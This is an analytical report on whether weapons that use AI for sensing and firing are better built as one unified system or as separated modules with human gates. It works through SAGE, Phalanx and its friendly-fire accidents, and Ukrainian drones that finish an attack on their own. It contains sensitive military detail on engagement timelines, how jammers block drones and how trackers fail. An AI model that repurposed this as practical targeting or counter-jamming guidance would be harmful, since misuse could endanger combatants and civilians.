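# One AI for sensing and firing, or separate modules with human gates: risks, cases and engineering assessment

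## From detection to firing: the functions and the two designs

A weapon system consists of a weapon and the sensors, computers and people that direct it. Before it can strike, a person or machine must find an object, follow it, identify it, decide whether to attack it and give the command to fire. Militaries call this sequence the kill chain, or the detect-to-engage sequence. Machines have done parts of it since the Second World War, and since the 1980s some air-defence systems have been able to complete the whole sequence without a person. Designers who now bring artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons can let one AI system carry out every step, or they can divide the steps among components and place a person or a physical safeguard before the shot.

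### The steps of an attack

Suppose a warship is patrolling near a commercial air route at a time of tension. Its radar *searches* the sky and picks up an unexpected aircraft 60 nautical miles away. Software *tracks* the aircraft by joining successive radar returns into a single path with a height, speed and course. The aircraft is flying towards the ship at 450 knots and will reach it in eight minutes. To *identify* it, the ship uses IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that sends a coded radio query which friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer comes, but this is only weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also be silent. The crew would also check airline schedules and listen for the aircraft's own radar. The captain then has to *decide* whether to warn it, wait or attack. *Release* is the command or physical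 act that fires the missile. Afterwards the crew *assess* the result, and fire again or stop.

Identification is a question of fact. Even when the identification is correct, the decision to fire also depends on the ship's orders, the rules of engagement and who else a missile might hit. An error at one step can affect every later step. If the tracking software swaps two aircraft whose paths cross, everyone after that point may be assessing the wrong aircraft, even if their reasoning is sound.

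The US Department of Defense's governing policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), divides the sequence into more engagement functions, including cueing targets to operators, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the weapon in its final approach. Designers can automate any of these and leave the others to people, so most real systems combine automated and human-controlled functions.

### Two designs and the ground between them

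In a *unified design*, one software system detects and identifies targets, decides whether to fire and gives the command, with no independent check between those steps. A *separated design* gives the steps to different components and has at least one *gate* between identification and firing, where the process stops unless a person or an independent device lets it continue.

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was an early separated design. The US Air Force deployed it from the late 1950s to defend against Soviet bombers, and at full size, according to MITRE, it had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centers and 3 combat centers. The radars searched for aircraft, and a computer in each direction center turned their data into tracks on screens, which operators in an air surveillance section watched. The *SAGE Talk Transcript* describes how these operators relayed any unidentified track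 to a separate identification section. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains that console operators used a light gun, a pointing device, to assign identification numbers to the aircraft on the display. The computer also highlighted which air defences were in range, and operators gave the order to engage. Later versions moved towards closer coupling. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) recounts that they could send updates straight to the weapons with no person in between.

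The same history from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, covers several weapons that sit elsewhere on the range:

| System | What people do | What the machine does alone | Between identification and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, late 1950s | Identify the track, order the attack | Builds tracks, lists defences in range | An operator must give the order |
| "Fido" homing torpedo, 1943 | Choose the submarine, drop the torpedo | Listens for the submarine and homes in | Nothing once the torpedo is in the water |
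| CAPTOR deep-water mine, 1979 | Choose the place, activate the mine | Detects and classifies a submarine, launches a torpedo | Nothing |
| LOCAAS loitering weapon, tested but never in service | Set the search area and the list of approved targets | Searches, matches, attacks | Nothing |
| Aegis (ships) and Patriot (land) in automatic mode, from the 1980s | Switch the mode on, watch | Selects and engages targets | An operator can override but need not consent |

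CAPTOR is close to a pure unified design, yet CNAS rates its risk of hitting the wrong thing as extremely low. The mine ignored surface ships, no civilian objects shared its depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. These conditions ruled out many of the wrong targets that a gate would otherwise have to screen out. LOCAAS operated without these conditions, and it could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles of land for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders declined to field it because the risk of a wrong attack grew with the area and length of the search. A data link could have let a person make the final decision, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

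US policy classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing targets, and hardly by how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A weapon is *autonomous* if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human action. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, though it may find them, rank them and time the shot by itself. A missile battery whose only gate is an automatic safety device would therefore count as autonomous in US terms, even though its design is separated. Outside the Pentagon, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. The US definitions may also change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*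 (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 policy and required yearly reviews after that.

One proposal for that update comes from CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), in which Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the software which merges sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns drones to them is itself a weapon system, because the lethal choice happens there and not in the drone. If they are right, inspecting only the drone could miss the place where the gate should be. They also write that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike. That standard is more demanding than this report's definition of a unified design, which requires no route planning and which CAPTOR met with 1970s electronics.

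### Three kinds of separation

Engineers can separate the steps in three ways, and people who call a system "modular" or "human-controlled" often mean only one of them. Separation *by function* assigns different steps to different software. Separation *by physical path* uses different hardware, sensors and wiring, so that a fault or false signal in one path does not reach the other. Separation *by authority* requires a person or another organisation to consent before the process continues.

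The warship can have any one of these without the others. Suppose four separate programs handle tracking, identification, threat ranking and fire control, but they all run on one computer, use the same radar and pass results along automatically. The ship will still fire at an aircraft that the identification program mislabels as hostile. This design falls between the two definitions because its software has separate modules but no human gate.

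If a single AI system replaced the four programs and did everything up to a recommendation, and the captain held a firing key, the separation would be by authority alone. The captain could refuse to fire, but everything the captain knew about the aircraft would come from the system that recommended shooting it.

A system would have physical separation alone if one program controlled the whole engagement with no person involved, but a mechanical switch on the launcher cut the firing circuit whenever the launcher pointed at the ship's own mast. This switch is an *interlock*, a device that physically blocks firing until a stated condition holds. It would work however badly the software failed, but it would not protect an airliner, because it responds only to the launcher's direction.

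Parts that look separate on a diagram can still depend on the same data or training. In SAGE, the surveillance and identification sections had different people and different jobs, but both worked from tracks produced by the direction center's computer. On the warship, requiring a second officer to confirm the captain's order adds little if both look at the same mislabelled symbol. Shared training data is a less visible form of the same problem. If two companies build identification networks from one set of radar recordings that contains no business jets, both networks may call a business jet a fighter, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or false input defeats several safeguards at once.

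### People, gates and time

A person is *in the loop* when nothing fires until that person approves, and *on the loop* when the system fires unless that person stops it. Only the in-the-loop arrangement creates a gate, because an on-the-loop system fires if the operator does nothing, whether the operator is satisfied, distracted or still reading the screen. US policy does not require either arrangement for all weapons, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed human-in-the-loop requirement a myth. The policy requires that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts from that review supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select equipment, such as incoming missiles,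 as targets.

The exemption exists because there may be too little time for a gate. The captain has eight minutes to deal with the aircraft at 60 miles. A missile skimming the waves at 600 knots might appear over the radar horizon only 15 miles out, which leaves 90 seconds for all six steps, and a supersonic one would leave well under a minute. A gate that takes two minutes to clear would be too slow to protect the ship from either missile.

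The sociologist Charles Perrow called this property *tight coupling* in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study that began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so fast or so directly that nobody can catch an error between them. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs: no room for delay, a fixed order of steps, only one way to reach the goal, little slack, and no buffers except those deliberately designed in. Perrow's second variable is complexity, the chance that small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can reverse a bad decision a week later. Perrow expected serious accidents to be rare but, in the long run, unavoidable in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. The entry's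 chart places military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents in this group.

In weapons, tight coupling can come from the threat or from the design. The incoming missile forces it on the ship. The slow aircraft leaves the crew minutes to decide, but a design that fires automatically at 50 miles prevents them from using that time. Perrow's theory also gives reason for caution about separating the modules. Tightly coupled systems need fast central decisions, while complex ones need people close to the work who can notice something odd, and Perrow saw no clear way to have both without a massive and inefficient redesign. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied the theory to US nuclear forces, went further and argued that extra safeguards may do more harm than good, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

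A human gate is also only a formality if the operator has too little time to decide. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defences. An operator can deliberately press a button in five seconds, but that is hardly enough time to question an identification, particularly for operators with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

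### Written rules and trained networks

Unified designs are older than modern AI. ARI describes the fire-control software of Aegis and Patriot as deterministic IF-THEN instructions written by programmers. A simplified rule for an Aegis warship might be: IF the aircraft gives no IFF reply, AND it is heading for the ship, AND it is faster than 400 knots, AND it is descending, THEN label it hostile. Such a rule can mislabel an aircraft, since an airliner with a faulty transponder descending toward a coastal airport would meet every condition. But the same input always gives the same output, and after an accident an investigator can read the rule and find the condition that caused the error.

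A neural network learns from labelled examples rather than from rules written by engineers. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. What it learns is spread across those numbers, and even its designers may be unable to explain a given answer. ARI worries more about how a network handles unfamiliar images. One trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Germany or Russia, and it may give wrong answers with full confidence and no warning.

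That can happen with a common type of classifier, a network that computes a raw score *z* for each class it was trained to recognize and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The share of class *i* is e^(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(*z*) over all classes. Raw scores of 5 for fighter, 2 for airliner and 1 for helicopter become about 94%, 5% and 2%. If the object is a business jet, a class the network was not trained on, the shares still add up to one, and the captain may read "94% fighter". The older target-recognition software that CNAS describes compared an object with a library of approved targets and did not attack if it found no match. Designers can add a similar "none of these" option to a network, but they have to build and test it against objects they did not think of.

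How much separation can achieve depends on whether the parts use written rules or trained networks. Engineers can inspect written rules by reading them, but they depend on testing for networks. They can test an identification network on its own only if it produces a checkable output, such as a label and a position. An end-to-end model, a single trained network that maps sensor data directly to actions, may produce no such intermediate output, and retraining it to fix one step can change its behaviour in all the others.

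Supporters of coupling start with the 90-second missile and the drone whose radio link an enemy has jammed, where a distant person's consent would arrive too late or not at all. They add that handovers lose information, since a step that receives only the word "hostile" cannot take into account how doubtful the label was. CNAS suggests that software that merged the data better might have prevented the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser with an overloaded command team, from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killing 290 people. Such software would not have required taking the decision away from the captain. Supporters of separation want an error in one step to stop there, each part to be checked by itself, and an identifiable person to answer for the shot. Supporters of coupling reply, in an argument developed in a Hoover Institution essay, that human control is greatest long before firing,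 in design, testing and training, and that people can be held responsible for their work at those stages. ARI points out that the two camps argue largely from the same facts, because speed and broken links make autonomy valuable and also leave nobody able to catch its mistakes.

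## Phalanx: a gun that searches, decides and fires by itself

Coupling sensing and firing is easiest to justify in a weapon that has only seconds to act, and navies have had one at sea since 1980. Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on a swivelling mount, with its own radars and computer, designed to shoot down anti-ship missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. By 2007 its makers had built about 900 for 22 navies, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. It combines search, threat evaluation, firing, cease-fire and other functions that separate, independent systems usually perform, according to a Navy fact sheet, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. This makes it a unified design when it runs in automatic mode.

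### From search to cease-fire

The search radar sweeps continuously and measures each object's bearing, range, height, speed and heading. The computer then applies a few written rules. It discards an object unless it is getting closer, is heading straight for the ship or could still turn and hit it, and is moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum that the crew can adjust. These rules do not identify the object. Phalanx does not use IFF, so a friendly jet's coded reply would make no difference.

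When an object passes, the mount turns to face it and a second radar, with a narrower and more precise view, takes over tracking at about 8 km. According to NavWeaps, the computer in the 1988 version, Block 1, ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 m and engages at 3,600 m. Other descriptions put the first shot nearer 2 km, when the computer calculates that a hit is most likely.

The gun fires up to 75 solid tungsten rounds a second, so a full magazine of 1,550 lasts about 20 seconds. Its main novelty was closed-loop spotting, in which the radar tracks the outgoing rounds as well as the missile. If the rounds are passing three metres to the left, the computer shifts the aim to the right and measures again, much as a gunner corrects by watching tracer. Finally, the computer assesses whether the target is still a threat, and stops or continues firing.

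Phalanx can also wrongly assess whether a target is still a threat. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then treated the falling wreck as a threat and fired again. Its rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

### What the crew controls

In automatic mode the operator is on the loop and can break off an engagement. In manual mode the computer does everything up to a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator fires. Manual mode therefore has a real human gate, but only the operator's authority to fire separates sensing from firing.

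The Block 1B version of 1999 added an infrared camera so the gun could also engage small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. The Navy describes the system as man-in-the-loop for these targets. An attacking speedboat and a fishing boat can have the same speed and course, so the old tests are of little use in telling them apart.

The crew also decide whether the gun is active at all, and this earlier human gate failed on the frigate USS Stark in May 1987. An Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the ship. The ship's Phalanx was in standby because nobody expected an attack. Both missiles hit and 37 sailors died.

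*Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that the Navy built Phalanx as a standalone defence and has since worked to connect it with Aegis. Phalanx can keep working when the ship's main combat system fails, so the ship can still defend itself. This independence does nothing to prevent Phalanx from firing when it shouldn't.

### The seconds available

Kunstmann describes the gun as built to respond automatically, faster than a human can. Dividing a missile's distance by its speed gives the time a human would have to react, which tests this claim. In *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, Tollast (2024) puts the speed of cruise missiles used by Yemen's Houthi forces at around 1,100 km/h, or roughly 300 m/s. A supersonic missile might fly at 850 m/s.

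| Distance from the ship | Significance | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,100 m | Block 1 computer ranks threats | 30 s | 11 s |
| 5,500 m | Maximum range of the shells | 18 s | 6.5 s |
| 3,600 m | Block 1 engages | 12 s | 4.2 s |
| 1,486 m | Maximum effective range | 5 s | 1.7 s |

Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said in a 2024 television report that a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Commander Justin Smith, captain of USS Mason, gave the same figure and said that the ship detects such missiles one to two minutes out. Both officers were describing the time available to a captain whose trained crew is already at work, so the figure is only a rough guide to how fast a person can judge. Phalanx can fire two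 seconds after detecting a target, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

If a decision to fire starts when a subsonic missile is 5,500 m away, the missile is 2,800 m away after nine seconds and 1,000 m away after fifteen, already well inside the gun's effective range. The supersonic missile reaches the ship before even the nine-second decision is complete.

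The crew would have more time if they started deciding at 9,100 m, when the computer ranks its threats, instead of at 5,500 m. Shells leaving the gun at 1,100 m/s take at least 1.35 seconds to travel 1,486 m. For the first shells to meet the missile at that distance, the gun has to open fire when the slow missile is about 1,900 m away, or when the fast one is about 2,600 m away. The crew would therefore have 24 seconds to approve a shot at the slow missile and under 8 seconds for the fast one.

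The time argument is therefore weaker than the five-second figure suggests when there is one subsonic missile and the operator is already watching the panel. It holds for a supersonic missile, and also for a salvo, since six separate nine-second decisions would take 54 seconds. It hardly applies to slow threats. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* describes a drone that dropped several thousand feet and accelerated towards the ship. The crew had time to manoeuvre and see what the drone would do before they judged it hostile and fired a missile.

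### Two accidents

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri off an Iraqi-held island. According to the Pentagon's account, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, an Iraqi shore battery fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. During the engagement, Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that decoys missiles. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a quick burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through thin plating and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

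The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* gives a different sequence. During the real attack, the missile was out of reach of Jarrett's gun, and The War Zone says the gun did not fire. Later that afternoon, another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a second missile. Missouri fired chaff in response to this false alarm. The cloud fell between Missouri and Jarrett, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it.

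In both versions, the radar was tracking chaff. A chaff cloud drifting on the wind should be too slow to pass the speed test. GulfLINK records only that the gun "malfunctioned". The cause could have been a hardware fault, or a rule that its programmers had not tested against chaff in those conditions.

A human gate would probably have helped. In manual mode, the operator would have seen a recommendation to fire in the direction of a friendly battleship that had just launched decoys. But if the later, false-alarm version is right, the operator would also have heard the warning and been expecting a missile. An interlock that blocked fire along Missouri's bearing would not have depended on what the operator expected. However, it would have left a blind sector in the frigate's defence, which the crew would have had to move as the ships moved.

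In the 1996 accident, a person did give the order to fire. The Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was exercising west of Hawaii on 4 June when its Phalanx hit a US Navy A-6E attack aircraft instead of the target it was towing, which was about six feet long. The aircraft was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots. Both aviators ejected and the destroyer's crew rescued them, as The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts.

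The plane and the target it was towing were on the same course at the same speed, with the plane in front. Any speed and course limits that allowed the gun to fire at the target would also have allowed it to fire at the plane. The Virginian-Pilot reported that Japanese defence officials nevertheless said afterwards that the gun's programming should have prevented it from hitting the plane, and that they first suspected a mechanical failure.

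Their investigation attributed the downing to human error. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain failed to notice the mistake. The exercise therefore had a human gate and a captain overseeing it, but neither prevented the shot.

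How avoidable the error was depends on how far the target trailed behind the aircraft, which is disputed. US officials said 2.5 miles, in which case the target would have arrived about 23 seconds after the aircraft and the officer only had to wait. A Japanese official said the cable was 100 metres long, a gap of about half a second at that speed, which is too short for anyone to have timed an order. A device that blocked the gun whenever a friendly IFF reply came from the line of fire would have protected the aircrew better than another officer watching the same fast drill. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that provide some of this protection by letting operators see what the gun is pointing at.

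### Combat use since 2024

The US military's CENTCOM (2024) announced that Houthi forces fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea on the night of 30 January 2024, and that the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without damage or injuries. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a defence official confirmed that the ship used its Phalanx when the missile was within a nautical mile. Until then, US destroyers had stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials cited in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At 300 m/s, a missile takes more than 40 seconds to cover eight miles, and five or six seconds to cover one.

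The official would not tell Military Times why the longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. The engagement is good evidence that a ship needs a last layer of defence. We can't infer much from it about how quickly people can react, because the officials did not disclose whether the gun was in automatic mode or how long the crew had been tracking the missile.

Phalanx-type guns were in action again on 7 May 2026, when Iranian missiles, drones and small boats attacked three US destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026) reported that no destroyer was hit. CBS News' *U.S. strikes 2 Iranian ports as American warships come under fire* describes a defence lasting several hours in which the ships fired their five-inch guns and close-in weapons while American Apache helicopters and other aircraft fought in support. Such an attack gives the crew a reason to leave the gun in automatic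 mode, but doing so is risky because friendly aircraft may come close.

### Limits in place of gates

A gate examines each target, whereas a limit reduces the chance that the weapon encounters the wrong object at all. The expected number of wrong engagements is roughly *N* × *p*, where *N* is the number of harmless objects that come within reach while the weapon is active, and *p* is the chance that one of them passes the threat test. Suppose *p* is as high as one half. On an empty stretch of sea where *N* is 0.01 a day, the gun would engage a wrong target about once in 200 days of continuous automatic operation. Beside an airfield with 20 approaches a day, it would average ten wrong engagements a day.

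Phalanx's short range and activation by the crew keep *N* low. Its shells fall within 5.5 km, mostly into water, and the crew can leave it in standby until they expect an attack. The speed and course rules keep *p* low for most ships and aircraft, and because the rules are written down, engineers can work out in advance what will meet them. The short range also reduces the damage when the other limits fail. Missouri was well beyond the gun's effective range, and all but one of the rounds that hit it had lost so much energy that they bounced off.

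The limits depend on the setting as much as on the gun. In 2005 the US Army put Phalanx on land to shoot down mortar rounds over its bases in Iraq, where tungsten rounds that missed would have fallen on people. The land version therefore fires explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air, as NavWeaps explains. In the two accidents, people had brought friendly ships or aircraft inside the envelope. In the Yūgiri accident, the tow aircraft made *N* equal to one by design, and *p* was also close to one.

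US practice reflects the same thinking. CNAS reports that the military has confined autonomous weapons to specific classes of target and restricted the area and duration of their searches. It adds that, for supervised air defences, a quick return to human control matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace, which is when *N* rises.

### Weapons without these limits

Lack of time is a weaker reason to remove the person from weapons with a longer range. A defender who can shoot farther out usually has more time to decide, and a wrong shot can hit more things. Phalanx has the least time and the shortest range, so the case for removing the person is strongest where the possible harm is small. However, a ballistic missile at Mach 5 or a massed raid can leave too little time to decide even at long range. Patriot has an automatic mode for such raids, and it may share the airspace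 with friendly aircraft.

The argument is different for a weapon that goes out looking for targets, because nothing is about to hit the people who launched it. If a loitering munition over a road waits 15 seconds for approval, the truck below may escape. That is a real military loss, but commanders can weigh it against the chance that the truck belongs to a farmer. Speed and course will not show whether it does, so the software has to classify the truck by appearance, probably with a trained network, and engineers can then estimate *p* only by testing. The Pentagon did not field LOCAAS, even with a list of approved targets and a bounded search area.

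Even for the ship gun, the time limit rules out a person who needs nine seconds, but not every independent check. A device that checks for a friendly IFF reply, or a camera system that can veto a shot but never order one, could act in a fraction of a second, well within the 1.7 seconds a supersonic missile allows. But a false veto would let the missile through, and the ship has no further layer of defence behind the gun.

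## Ukrainian drones that finish an attack without a radio link

The radio link to a small attack drone tends to fail just before impact. Ukrainian and Russian engineers have responded with software that completes the attack on its own after a person has picked the target. The drone's pilot usually has more time than a ship's crew under missile attack.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such strike near the occupied village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone had seen signs that a Russian drone team was using abandoned warehouses, and jamming had already stopped two ordinary attack drones. A pilot called Lipa then flew in a Bumblebee, a quadcopter supplied by a venture of Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. Lipa's navigator checked the camera picture against a digital map and agreed that they had found the building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone dived,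 lost contact on the way down, and still hit the wall. It was unclear whether the strike harmed any soldiers.

### Why the link fails near the target

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching the camera feed through goggles. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar. A small jammer is enough because it is much closer to the drone than the pilot is. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so if the pilot is 10 km away and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres away, the jamming reaches the drone (10,000/200)² = 2,500 times stronger than the pilot's commands.

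The video signal from the drone to the pilot often fails because a hill or building blocks it as the drone descends. Even when the link works, the video can be delayed by two to three seconds, and in that time a truck at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres.

### From lock-on to impact

Terminal guidance steers the drone during the part of the flight where the radio link is weakest. One maker, The Fourth Law, sells a module for this, made up of a camera and a small computer board, that costs $50 to $100 according to CSIS. The company's own drone costs about $480 including the module and flies at up to 80 km/h, according to *The Fourth Law* in Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

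With the VGI-9, another common module, the pilot enters a PIN before the mission to activate the targeting function, then flies towards the target area. If jamming breaks the link on the way, a cruise mode can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock, and the drone flies itself into the selected point. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly during this final approach.

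The Fourth Law's module uses two algorithms for this last stage, one to follow the target in the image and one to fly the drone. A neural network continually redraws the target's outline. Russia's Tyuvik drone also strikes by itself after an operator chooses the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

### What the software can recognise

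Software can follow an object without identifying it. A typical tracker stores the patch of image that the pilot marked, then finds the most similar patch in each new frame. It updates the stored patch as it goes, because the object looks larger and different as the drone approaches. During a test of the Underdog module, made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, the pilot's cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, and the software offered to lock on to it.

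Some modules also recognise types of target. According to CSIS, the ZIR kit identifies infantry, tanks, artillery, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, and locks on from 1 km. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that The Fourth Law's module has a mode tuned for armoured targets. These labels describe a vehicle's appearance, so "minivan" covers vehicles driven by soldiers as well as those driven by farmers.

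Recognition also fails in ordinary conditions. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots had spotted, including tanks in fields (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). Snow or a new coat of paint can cause errors in a network trained without examples of them. A drone also can't lock onto a target so distant that it covers too few pixels. At a range of 1 km, a camera with a 90-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide captures a strip 2 km across, so each pixel covers about 1.6 metres and a six-metre truck is about four pixels long.

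### Evidence on hit rates

The best-known figures come from CSIS. Its interviewees in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a much higher success rate without guidance. The other two sets of figures below come from manufacturers.

| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
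|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | Commentary |
| Ukraine's Arms Monitor | Not stated | About 80%, a two- to fourfold gain | Figures for The Fourth Law's products |
| The New York Times | Not stated | Over 70% | Sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee |

The two baselines probably describe different pilots. CSIS also reports success rates of 10 to 15% for most cheap FPV missions and 30 to 50% for highly skilled operators. Guidance would therefore help a novice far more than an expert. A captain in the brigade that flew the Borysivka mission and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. A pilot in another brigade, quoted by Euromaidan Press, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that performs poorly against vehicles on rough ground.

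CSIS adds that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may well be the hit-rate estimate in another form rather than independent confirmation. The average number of launches per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, which gives about eight at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

None of these figures comes with a count of launches and misses under comparable conditions. A maker can also choose what to divide hits by. If crews launch 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock on and 45 hit, the rate is 75% per lock but 45% per launch. Crews save Bumblebees for important missions. The units that received them are among Ukraine's best managed, so their results would probably be above average with any drone.

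The figures for 2026 mostly show how widely Ukraine uses the guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it spread to short-range quadcopters in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Janes, the defence publisher, cites a source who said that most strikes by the Hornet, one of those fixed-wing drones, used AI guidance and targeting. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. That count leaves out misses, so it gives no hit rate, and even a hit rate would not show how many of the hits were on the right target.

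### The gate at lock-on

The weapon release for an FPV drone is the moment the operator switches on the target lock, not takeoff, which doesn't commit anyone to a particular target. Because a person makes that decision, this is a separated design with a person in the loop, and US policy would class it as semi-autonomous. DroneXL (2026) reports that a human also still finds the target and commits the strike with a newer drone that can lock on to a vehicle from 1,000 metres.

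The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone steers until impact and can turn away at any moment while the link works. With terminal guidance, the last decision the pilot can count on making comes at lock-on. At 80 km/h, or 22 m/s, a lock at 400 metres comes 18 seconds before impact. By summer 2025 NORDA had extended its lock range from 400 to 2,000 metres, which is 90 seconds of flight at that speed. A longer lock range gets the drone past more jamming, but the pilot has to decide earlier, from a smaller image of the target.

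A gunner can't recall an artillery shell either, and it may spend as long in the air, but it lands near where the gunner aimed. The drone may not, because it follows an image wherever the image moves.

Suppose a pilot locks on to a parked army truck from 1,000 metres, 45 seconds before impact. A jammer near the truck blocks the link within 250 metres, so the pilot loses contact after 34 seconds, 11 seconds before impact. Twenty seconds after lock-on, a tractor carrying two farm workers pulls up beside the truck. The drone is still 556 metres away, and a pilot who is watching has nearly 14 seconds to notice the tractor and turn the drone away. If the tractor instead arrives 36 seconds after lock-on, the drone is 200 metres away and nobody can stop it. The software continues the attack because it is following the truck, and the truck's appearance hasn't changed.

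Suppose that, at 36 seconds, a civilian van of the same colour drives in front of the truck and hides it. The tracker scores each patch of the new frame for similarity to its stored image. The truck was scoring 0.9 and the van scores 0.75. If the software stops tracking only when the score falls below 0.6, it moves its box to the van, updates its stored image and follows the van when it drives off, without detecting that it has lost the truck. A threshold of 0.8 would end this attack, but it would also end many attacks on the right target in which the truck turned a corner and its score fell to 0.7.

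In NORDA's test, which the Times reporter watched, the drone chased a car for half an hour and the driver couldn't escape it. The drone had a clear view of a single slow vehicle in daylight, with no traffic or parked cars that the lock could drift to. The pilot took back control just before each impact, over an unjammed radio link.

### Drones said to choose their own targets

Some designs fall between a drone that finishes an attack on a marked truck and one that flies to a road and looks for a truck. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, makes software that flies a long-range drone to a port or airfield and then finds a particular kind of target there, such as a fuel tank or a parked aircraft. One pilot told The New York Times that he flew more than 100 missions with it in 2025. He said he went to places where reconnaissance had already found something valuable, then handed control to the software,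 which had to find the chosen target again.

The company's founder also said the company had developed quadcopters able to attack soldiers with or without a person in the loop. A pilot can abort an attack the software has selected, but if the link fails, the drone could search for and attack targets on its own. The newspaper could not establish whether this had happened.

Sources disagree about how autonomous the Hornet is. The Janes yearbook on unmanned aircraft says it can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, while RSIS says that drones of its type home in "semi-autonomously". Ukrainian crews told The New York Times that the Bumblebee, from the same company, needs a person to designate the target. Both descriptions of the Hornet could be accurate if its software can do more than crews let it do. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that small groups of Ukrainian drones decide among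 themselves which drone attacks first and when, but that is different from choosing the target.

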